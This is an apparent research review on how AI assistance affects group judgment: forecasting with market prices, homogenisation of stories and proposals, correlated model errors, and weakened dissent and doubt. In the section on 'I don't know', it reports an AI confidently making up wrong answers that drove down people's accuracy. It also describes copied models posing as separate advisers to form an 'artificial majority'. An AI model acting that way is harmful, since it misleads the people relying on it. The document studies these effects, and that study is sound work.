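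Combining an AI's forecasts with the market's can beat the market even when the AI is the worse forecaster, provided the two are wrong in different places. If the AI gets a share *w* of the weight and the market gets the rest, the combined score is the weighted average of their two scores, minus *w*(1 − *w*) times the average squared difference between their forecasts. With equal weights, the average of the two scores is 0.118, which is 0.0076 worse than the market's, so the AI's forecasts must typically differ from the market's by about 17 percentage points for the mixture to beat the market. With a quarter of the weight on the AI, about 14 points is enough. An AI that copied the market price would add nothing, which is why Good Judgment's question about copying matters.

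The researchers ran this test on past events, and keeping later information out of search results is difficult. About 1.65% of the results leaked some, for example because somebody had updated an old article after the event. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat such leaks as a reason to prefer live tests. Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test, in which their system came close to the market's accuracy.

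Experiments with people gave similar results. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still, much as the hybrid confirmation tree did better than advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people and software agents trade in small markets on whether repeat studies would confirm published findings. Markets with both kinds of trader did as well as or better than markets of agents alone in most fields, though not in marketing or education. There were only five studies per field, and the agents were much simpler than today's language models.

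### Does the gain come from facts or from weighing them?

If AI helps forecasters only by fetching news, as a search engine does, better access to information would be enough to explain its success. Alur and colleagues came closest to separating that effect from improved judgment. They ran their system on ForecastBench's market questions with and without a search tool, and with and without the market price.

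| What the AI had | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search, no price | 0.116 |
| The price but no search | 0.103 |
| Search but no price | 0.085 |
| Search and the price | 0.075 |
| *For comparison: the price alone, without any AI* | 0.096 |

Search made the largest difference, so facts clearly matter. The second row is more awkward for the view that facts are all that matters. An AI that could see the price but couldn't search did worse than the price itself. It had been given a good answer and talked itself out of it. (There were only 76 questions, so small differences between rows shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

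Search also helped only when the AI did it well. On the full set of questions, a system without search scored 0.123. A system that sent three queries through the weaker of two search services did almost no better, at 0.122. One that used the better service and chose each query based on what it had just read scored 0.114. Choosing the next query requires an idea of what the answer depends on. This is the intelligence analysts' foraging loop, and it takes judgment, even if the output looks like just a set of articles.

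Other gains did not come from new facts. Single runs of the same AI on the same question varied a good deal, and averaging them helped. Asking a language model to read all the forecasts and pick the best answer did worse than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The researchers also found that models hedge. A model might forecast 60% for an event with an 85% chance. Under the rule above, this adds an average penalty of 0.25² = 0.0625, which is more than the difference between a model with neither aid and one with both. A formula that pushes forecasts away from 50% corrects for this without adding information. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 60% (odds of 3 to 2) into 69% (9 to 4).

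Metaculus has similar evidence from eight pairs of bots that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. The bot that reasoned more won in every pair. Among eleven bots that shared one model but used different search set-ups, the differences in score were mostly small enough to be luck. This suggests that once a bot has a decent supply of news, more reasoning helps it more than a different search set-up.

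Market prices blur the distinction between improving judgment and improving access to information. Anybody can look up a price, and it helps a weak forecaster more than any amount of news. Dominus found that ForecastBench's basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, where always forecasting 50% would score 50. But the price is the combined judgment of other people who had money at stake. Access to information can therefore make a group much more accurate without the group judging anything itself, when that information consists of other people's conclusions.

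### What people still add

Good Judgment argues that people keep an edge where data are scarce. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company quotes its chief executive, Warren Hatch, as saying that machines are "backward looking by definition" in such conditions. People also lack data from the future, so this is weak evidence that they forecast better. The company offers better evidence in two cases, though it chose them itself and sells the forecasts. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets swung towards the view that the US central bank would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. In September 2025 they were surer of a rate cut than either the market or an AI system that the Financial Times had tested, and were right again.

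De Neufville now thinks that hard-to-explain judgment matters less than it once seemed. On this view, people often use it because the proper analysis would take too long, and an AI can do in half an hour what takes a person a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville thinks the remaining task is working out how to use forecasts. Decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it, and a 60% forecast alone doesn't help much with that. People also still decide which questions are worth asking, though an AI can suggest some.

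People who forecast only as well as an AI can still improve on its accuracy, and doing so only requires getting forecasts from both and averaging them. If a human team and an AI have the same Brier score, the averaged forecast beats both by a quarter of the mean squared difference between the team's forecasts and the AI's. If those forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the gain is 0.01, about three times the gap between Alur and colleagues' system and the superforecasters on ForecastBench.

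The gain from averaging depends on how much the forecasters and the AI disagree. If the forecasters open the AI's answer first and then adjust it by perhaps 4 points, as people with a deadline tend to do, the gain shrinks to 0.0004.

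## Does AI assistance make people think alike?

Forecasters who read an AI's answer before settling on their own may give a similar one. If many people consult the same AI, their answers may also become more like one another's, which researchers call homogenisation. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett describes a 2026 opinion paper by computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California. They argue that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think, and that this could reduce humanity's collective wisdom.

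Most of the experiments study creative work, where variety is usually welcome. It's less clear that thinking alike is bad in a medical team, since the doctors should agree that a patient has a clot in her lung if she does.

### Measuring likeness

Most researchers measure likeness with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Each list can be drawn as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two texts depends on the angle between their arrows, and is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers measure how typical a text is of its group by comparing its arrow with the average of all the others.

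Here are three metaphors for a dull lecture, with invented lists of only two numbers each.

| Metaphor | Numbers | Similarity to the average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Watching paint dry | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Watching grass grow | 0.96, 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Swimming through wet cement | 0.28, 0.96 | 0.41 |

The scores average 0.69. If the third writer replaces the cement with an AI's suggestion, "waiting for a download" (0.80, 0.60), the average rises to 0.92.

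This measure may score opposite conclusions as similar. "We should hire her" and "we should not hire her" share a subject and nearly all their words, so an embedding model may well place them close together. The score also can't show whether a text is any good, or whether two texts are alike in their ideas or only in their style. Different embedding models give very different numbers, so only comparisons within a study mean much. Some studies have human experts rate the variety instead, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026).

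### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some wrote unaided, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

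Writers with access to five AI-generated ideas produced stories that scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable the story was. The gains were mainly among writers who had scored poorly on an earlier creativity test. The most creative writers did about as well with or without AI.

But the AI-assisted stories were also more like one another. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity to the rest of the group rose by 0.9 points with one AI idea and 0.7 points with five. The unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points, so Doshi and Hauser put the increase at about a tenth of the range. This is a rough comparison, because a range depends on the two most extreme stories. The AI-assisted stories were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that writers were anchoring on what they had read.

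Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the AI, but if all writers use it, readers get a narrower set of stories. The experiment may overstate the problem for some kinds of use, because the AI ideas for each topic came from the same fixed request to GPT-4. A writer who first gave the AI a personal detail, such as a grandfather's fishing boat, would presumably get a less standard idea.

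de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that AI use made people's creative output more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, an AI-assisted piece picked at random would be more typical of its group than an unassisted one about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. That is small for any one person, though it could add up across the more than a billion people who now use AI.

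The effect was stronger for defined problems, such as improving public transport, than for completely open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Most committee work resembles the public transport task. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using the AI, and a small effect in essays and artworks from outside the laboratory. Dolan notes that both findings rest on few studies.

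### Supplying the ideas or polishing them

The effect may depend on which part of the work the AI does. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), 644 people wrote metaphors for things like their most boring class or messiest room, each with a short explanation. One group worked alone. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, with explanations, before writing. A third wrote their own metaphors, then got suggestions from GPT-4o for the explanations only.

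The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others on the same subject. Higher scores mean less variety.

| | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI only helped explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Other writers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Variety fell clearly when the AI supplied ideas, but hardly at all when it only helped with explanations. Without AI, non-native speakers, who reported 34 native languages between them, produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. This difference was no longer detectable when the AI supplied the ideas.

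The AI could not have changed the third group's metaphors, because people in that group had finished them before it appeared. But when Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, the third group's work was also more alike than the unaided group's, and the increase was at least as large as for people who had received ideas. The simplest reading is that AI makes people's work more alike in whichever part it writes. For a committee, the explanation can matter as much as the idea. If five members choose candidates on their own and then have an AI write up their reasons, the committee may hear five similar arguments and miss an unusual private observation worth discussing.

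The AI's ideas improved the ratings of individual metaphors, mostly the weaker ones. Among native speakers, the ideas raised originality scores by about 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom of the distribution and 4.5 near the top. Among non-native speakers, only the lowest-scoring metaphors became more original.

Dong and Yakura also tested whether AI could replace a varied group of people. They gave three language models descriptions of each real writer, including age, education, politics and first language, and asked the models to write as that person. Every simulated group produced less variety than every human group, including the group that had received AI ideas. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75% of the variety of the unaided writers. Making the output more random helped only up to a point, and at the highest setting about one word in seven from GPT-4o mini was gibberish.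 Twelve customers imitated by a chatbot would therefore probably be more alike than twelve real ones, at least with the models tested.

### Taking turns with an AI

Variety can survive when the AI is another member of the group. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass". Each guess earned a score of up to about 202 for how close its meaning was to the hidden word. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and whoever played a round saw the best guess from earlier rounds. Some games had a different person in each round, some had one person throughout, and some had only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In mixed games, people and Gemini each played about half the rounds, and the people weren't told that they might be playing with an AI.

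| | Average of the best scores in each game |
|---|---|
| People and AI | 120 |
| One person playing every round | 114 |
| Different people | 113 |
| AI only | 95 |

The mixed groups' lead over people in this table could easily be due to chance. But their lead was statistically significant when the researchers compared the best score in each round, so mixed groups seem to have searched better across the rounds, though it's unclear whether they finished closer to the word.

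Their guesses were also about as varied as those of groups of different people, while the AI alone kept to a narrow range of meanings. Li and colleagues think that people's broader guesses got the AI out of dead ends, and that the AI then searched promising areas efficiently. Games that mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 instead of people went little better than games with Gemini alone.

The groups that included people made less varied guesses on the words they got closest to. This fall in variety was partly a sign of success, because a group that has worked out that the word has to do with navigation should stop guessing musical instruments.

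### Chemists and marketers at Procter & Gamble

Workplaces often put different people on a team because they see different things. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI affects those differences in a 2024 experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. The 791 staff who took part spent a day developing proposals for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. They worked alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial person, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4.

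Experts rated the quality of the proposals without knowing how they were produced. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. The experts also rated how technical each proposal was. Among people working alone without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-based ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared.

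Pairs' proposals changed too. Without AI, they tended to be either technical or commercial, probably because the more influential partner's view prevailed. With AI, more of them fell in between.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues mostly present this as a gain in breadth, which seems right for any single proposal. A chemist's idea for a nappy is better if it takes account of what parents will pay, and proposals didn't score lower for being more or less technical. The AI also didn't make quality more uniform. The gap between people's best and worst ideas stayed about the same, and pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for people working alone without it.

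Dell'Acqua and colleagues also report, in an endnote, that AI-assisted proposals were more similar in meaning to one another. Many participants took more than three quarters of their final text from the AI, so some of the balance in their proposals was probably the AI's and not their own. The similarity hardly matters if the company wants one sound proposal for each problem, but it is a disadvantage if the company collects a hundred proposals in the hope that one will be unlike anything it has tried.

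The experiment doesn't show that the chemists stopped thinking like chemists, because nobody tested them without the AI afterwards. But a manager reading their proposals would find it harder to tell what the chemist knew that the marketer didn't. (Procter & Gamble has given money to the Harvard institute behind the research, one researcher had been a paid consultant to the company, and four of the authors work there. The researchers say they kept full independence.)

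### Why asking several AIs is not like asking several people

Consulting several AIs instead of one helps a group less than consulting several people would, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones, even when different companies had made them.

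Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so wrong answers can be expected to overlap more than they would with random picking. But the overlap among models is large enough to undermine a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not reliably pick the correct answer.

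Newer models have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If every model is wrong, no vote among their answers can be right. On one set of mathematics problems, the models were all wrong at once 5.2% of the time, more than twice as often as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. In a smaller group of 15 models answering questions on mixed subjects, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (0.46) than between models from the same company (0.53). Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats using the best one.

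Some of this shared error could come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would make every good model look wrong on the same question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. About 5.5% of the answers in the keys looked suspect, but removing them barely changed the shared error. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula given earlier for correlated errors, two answers from the same model are worth about 1.05 independent answers, and two from different models are worth about 1.26. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters.

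*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This comparison is probably unfair, because the human figure comes from earlier research on other questions and the models' errors were measured as the gaps between their forecasts and what happened. If two forecasters give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 points, even if 30% was the best possible forecast. Good human forecasters would share much of this error too. The study by Abels and Lenaerts described earlier offers a better comparison, because people and models judged the same headlines. The models' mistakes overlapped far more than people's did.

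Choosing models for their differences may help. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a formula that learned how best to combine 15 models gave more weight to those whose errors differed from the others'. A model's individual accuracy hardly affected its weight.

### When is it good to agree?

An anthology is worse when its stories are alike. When people's judgments become alike, the harm comes from shared errors, since people also agree when they are all correct.

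In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% would have been shut out, so the models clearly agreed a great deal. But if every firm had judged perfectly by the same standard, all 20 would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have got no interview. The share of people shut out therefore doesn't show whether the models shared mistakes or recognised the same strong applicants.

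The sizes of the effects in creative work therefore don't carry over to judgment. A rise in the similarity of stories is almost no guide to how often a panel of doctors will be wrong together. People's tendency to move towards the AI's suggestions probably does carry over. Doshi and Hauser's writers moved towards the AI's ideas, and Fügener and colleagues' participants followed the same bad suggestions about photographs. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) also cites earlier research in which AI writing assistance steered people towards viewpoints that the model favoured, which would affect a committee more directly than shared preferences in style.

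There is little evidence on whether AI has already made people's judgments more alike outside experiments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked at 179 questions on Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the AI models' forecasts, but no more than expected if people were moving towards the truth. However, the second forecast in each comparison was the first one after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for about two months, so the study provides very little evidence about forecasters in 2026. The analysis also had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

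The creative findings apply most directly when a group is still listing possibilities. The hospital team wanted variety while it was working out what might be wrong with the patient, and agreement only once a scan had shown a clot. At Procter & Gamble, AI helped people more with generating ideas than with choosing among them. Participants wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. The AI improved the average idea, but people using it picked their own best idea only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for guessing. The ideas they chose were still better, because they had better ones to choose from.

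Forming a view before consulting the AI may also help a group keep its own ideas. Dong and Yakura cite research in which people kept more original ideas when they thought alone before turning to a language model.

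## Does AI assistance weaken dissent and doubt?

A group gains nothing from its members' different views if they keep those views to themselves. Dissent means openly holding or voicing a view against the one the group is settling on. Groups easily lose dissent because the dissenter faces the awkwardness immediately, while any benefit comes later and goes to the whole group. They easily lose doubt too, because a colleague who says "I don't know" can seem less useful than one who guesses.

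### How one dissenter changes a group

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, describe an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch on a visual task with an obvious answer. When everyone else gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it in 37% of trials on average. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist known for research on dissent, told Ilaria Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a majority gets its power from being unanimous. One person who dissents frees the others to say what they think, even if the dissenter is also wrong.

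Nemeth adds that a jury's final verdict matches the majority on its first ballot almost 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence of pressure from the majority than it looks, because the jurors all heard the same trial and the majority may have had the better case.

The psychologist Serge Moscovici thought that a majority mostly gets compliance, where people agree aloud but still disagree in private. He thought a minority can change what people actually see or believe, but only if it is consistent. In a 1969 experiment, Moscovici and colleagues had two actors in a group of six call blue slides green. The other four answered "green" about 8% of the time when the actors were consistent, but hardly ever when they wavered.

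Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's view instead of waiting for a real dissenter. Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real dissent. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), each participant discussed a compensation case and learned that two others also favoured a low sum. A fourth person either agreed, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for a high sum because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers wrote all the messages in advance, so the sincere and the assigned dissenter used identical arguments.

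Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held, whereas those who heard sincere dissent thought in new directions. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere dissent did better than three versions of the devil's advocate, including one in which the group knew that the advocate really held the assigned position. So assigning the role seems in itself to weaken the argument.

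These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether people reached the right decision. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites other research in which devil's advocates improved groups' decisions. Still, Nemeth's findings are a reason to doubt that an AI can replace a dissenting colleague, since an AI devil's advocate disagrees on instruction.

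### Five advisers who agree

People may give more weight to an AI's agreement than to its dissent. Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 260 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had each of them judge 50 profiles on one question, either whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, while people's first answers were right in 64%.

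Final accuracy was somewhat higher with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. On income, for example, it was 73.7% compared with 70.6%. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. How much the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows how often people switched to the AI majority's answer when it contradicted their own.

| Vote among the AIs | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
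|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Much of this is sensible. If advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a 2–1 majority is right 70% of the time and a 3–0 majority 93%. A 4–1 majority is also right 93% of the time, because accuracy depends on how many votes the majority leads by, but people followed it less often than a 3–0 majority on all three tasks. One dissenting AI reduced the majority's influence by more than the evidence justified, perhaps because people go by the share of advisers who agree. The comparison is rough, since it involves different people, about 30 in each group, and the advisers weren't fully independent.

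Unanimity among the AI advisers did the most harm when they were wrong. When people's first answer about income was right, they kept it only 21% of the time after three AIs unanimously disagreed, but 60% of the time when one AI agreed with them. The figures were 42% and 75% for questions about reoffending, and 32% and 65% for questions about dating.

People don't have to fear an AI's disapproval as they might fear a colleague's, and participants who felt more pressure from the AIs switched more often in only one of the six combinations of task and larger panel. Participants seem mainly to have treated the AIs' agreement as evidence. When another 88 people saw three advisers with names and faces, accuracy didn't change. But agreement between AI models is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models share many errors. Anybody can also copy a model and present the copies as separate advisers,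 which Tsuchiya and Baba call an "artificial majority".

### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied doubt in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some people could consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so the AI nearly always made up a wrong answer.

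In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers recorded in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results of one of these, in which the paid participants saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two.

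| Answers to the six questions | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

Under this payment rule, declining a question costs nothing, and answering is worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. Based on the percentages in the table, the average paid participant lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

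Payment helped somewhat. Paid participants consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and overrode it more often. But the AI still removed most of the doubt people would otherwise have expressed. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search engines, and people declined to answer 1% of questions without payment and 7% with it.

The AI also made people more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. Sensemaking theory would predict something like this, since people tend to stop looking once they have a plausible account.

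Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was bad. But the participants didn't know it was bad, and nobody told them when they were wrong. Someone who gets an answer from a usually reliable source has no reason to keep saying "I don't know". GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. The experiments therefore don't show how often today's assistants mislead people, and the researchers haven't yet tested what happens when the advice is mostly correct.

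The fall in right answers is harder to excuse. Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, people got 27.5% of questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. Some people must have given up an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly.

Participants worked alone, but the loss of "I don't know" answers could matter more in a group. Suppose two members of a committee of five know the answer and the other three don't. If those three admit it, the group follows the two who know. If they each ask the same AI and accept a wrong answer, they outvote the two who know. If the AI is right, the committee gets the answer it would have reached anyway. The AI helps only when nobody knows, so the committee would do best to ask its members first.

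### An AI that argues back

Chiang and colleagues tried to use AI to reduce over-reliance on AI advice, which they had earlier found to be greater in groups than in individuals. In the new experiment, 120 groups of two or three people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a program called RiskComp. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants who had few previous offences. In the cases used in the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others.

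Some groups also had a devil's advocate that ran on GPT-3.5. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority. One version posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing more. The other read every message and replied to arguments that supported the position under attack with a sentence or two questioning the reasoning.

Only the interactive version that opposed RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate. The evidence is thin, because this was the best of four versions and its p-value was 0.047. If none of them worked and the tests were independent, at least one would still reach the usual 5% threshold about 19% of the time. The gain came mainly from cases like those RiskComp was trained on, not from the defendants it judged least accurately. Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a company that chose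 its software by user ratings would probably have dropped the one version that helped.

The hiring facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested also raised objections, but committees that used it ended up unanimous more often. An objection from an AI can make a group reconsider without making any member more willing to keep disagreeing.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* studied group members who have a reason to keep quiet. Each of 24 groups in South Korea had three "seniors" and one "junior", and their instructions led the junior to prefer a different option from the seniors. The seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Every group made one decision without AI. For another decision, half of the groups had a GPT-4o agent that questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior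 could also send the agent private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this.

| Juniors' average ratings, out of 7 | No AI | AI objects | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfaction with how the group decided | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel was meant to protect the juniors, but they felt less safe with it because they watched the seniors ignore their arguments when the AI relayed them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Nemeth's experiments suggest that assigned dissent is easier to dismiss than sincere dissent, and the relay may have made the juniors' sincere dissent look assigned.

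The AI that only raised its own objections gave the juniors another dissenting voice. In an interview for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior who had used a similar agent said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But this support didn't give the juniors influence, since final decisions followed the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Each of the two AI arrangements included only 12 juniors, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

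### Staying in the room with people who disagree

Dissent also disappears when people who disagree stop talking to each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) had 711 people discuss a controversial topic in chat rooms of three or four. The discussion ran for four three-minute rounds, and people could switch rooms along the way. Some received AI-suggested messages based only on their own opinion, while others received suggestions that also took the rest of the room's opinions into account.

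With suggestions based only on their own opinions, people sorted themselves by opinion about as much as without AI. With suggestions that considered the others, the rooms became more mixed. Many people used few or none of the suggestions, but the conversations still became friendlier, and friendlier conversations helped to keep mixed rooms together. Simply telling people to write in this considerate way had no detectable effect. (The researchers ran that comparison separately, in May 2026, so the participants may have differed in other ways.)

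The experiment suggests that a writing assistant can affect who stays in a conversation, and that the effect depends on whose perspective the assistant considers. Most assistants consider only the user's. But a good discussion takes more than keeping people with different views in it, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone judged the topic better. Its participants were also strangers who talked for 12 minutes, which is very different from a team that has to keep working together.

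### How the Habermas Machine drafts a common statement

The best-known attempt to help people who disagree is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built it at Google DeepMind and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. They tested it on 5,734 people in the UK with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

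Groups usually had five members, who never talked to each other directly. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model read all the opinions and drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts, and the system then held a simulated election. In a hypothetical group, three members want a lower voting age and two don't.

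| Predicted ranking | Lower it to 16 | Keep it at 18 and teach more politics | Lower it for local elections first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm supporters | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| One cautious supporter | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Two opponents | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

The election compares the drafts in pairs. The local-elections draft beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one person ranks it first. Adding a near-copy of a draft doesn't split its supporters' votes, which matters because language models often produce near-copies.

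The members then ranked the system's statements themselves, and each wrote a private criticism of the winner. The models used the criticisms to draft new statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, the members chose between the best first statement and the best revised one. Each question took about 15 minutes.

Minority objections entered the text through revision. Tessler and colleagues measured this by using an embedding model to place opinions and statements on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The measure is approximate, since a written opinion's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in people's own ratings of their position.

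### Did people agree, or only endorse?

In 75 groups, an extra participant was trained to mediate and promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, and their statements were shorter, but members still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Members preferred revised statements to first ones in 64% to 68% of choices. In a further experiment, they preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions that ignored them, so they weren't favoring revisions just because they had put effort into criticizing the first versions.

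People's opinions also changed. Among groups that used the AI mediator, the share in which all five members were on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In other groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. The mediated process therefore increased agreement more than exposure to other views alone. Neither set of groups had a real conversation, so the comparison doesn't show whether the AI did better than one.

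Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, and minorities grew in 20% to 26%. Members' opinions therefore tended to move towards the majority, even though the statements gave the minority extra weight. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved further when more of their statements leaned towards the majority, which suggests that members weren't just following slanted text.

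The obvious objection is that a well-worded consensus can hide a conflict. Suppose the apple growers' cooperative used the machine to decide about its old trees, and all twelve members endorsed the statement "We will modernise the slope at a pace that respects its history." Both the member who wants to keep a grandparent's trees and the member who wants to cut them down in March could accept that sentence, and they would not discover their disagreement until someone came to fell the trees.

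*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two critics. Volpe (2025) argues that a machine built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas didn't want discussion organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) points out that every choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in an idea of what deliberation is for. On this view, endorsement alone is a poor test, because people must also be able to trace and contest how the machine represents them.

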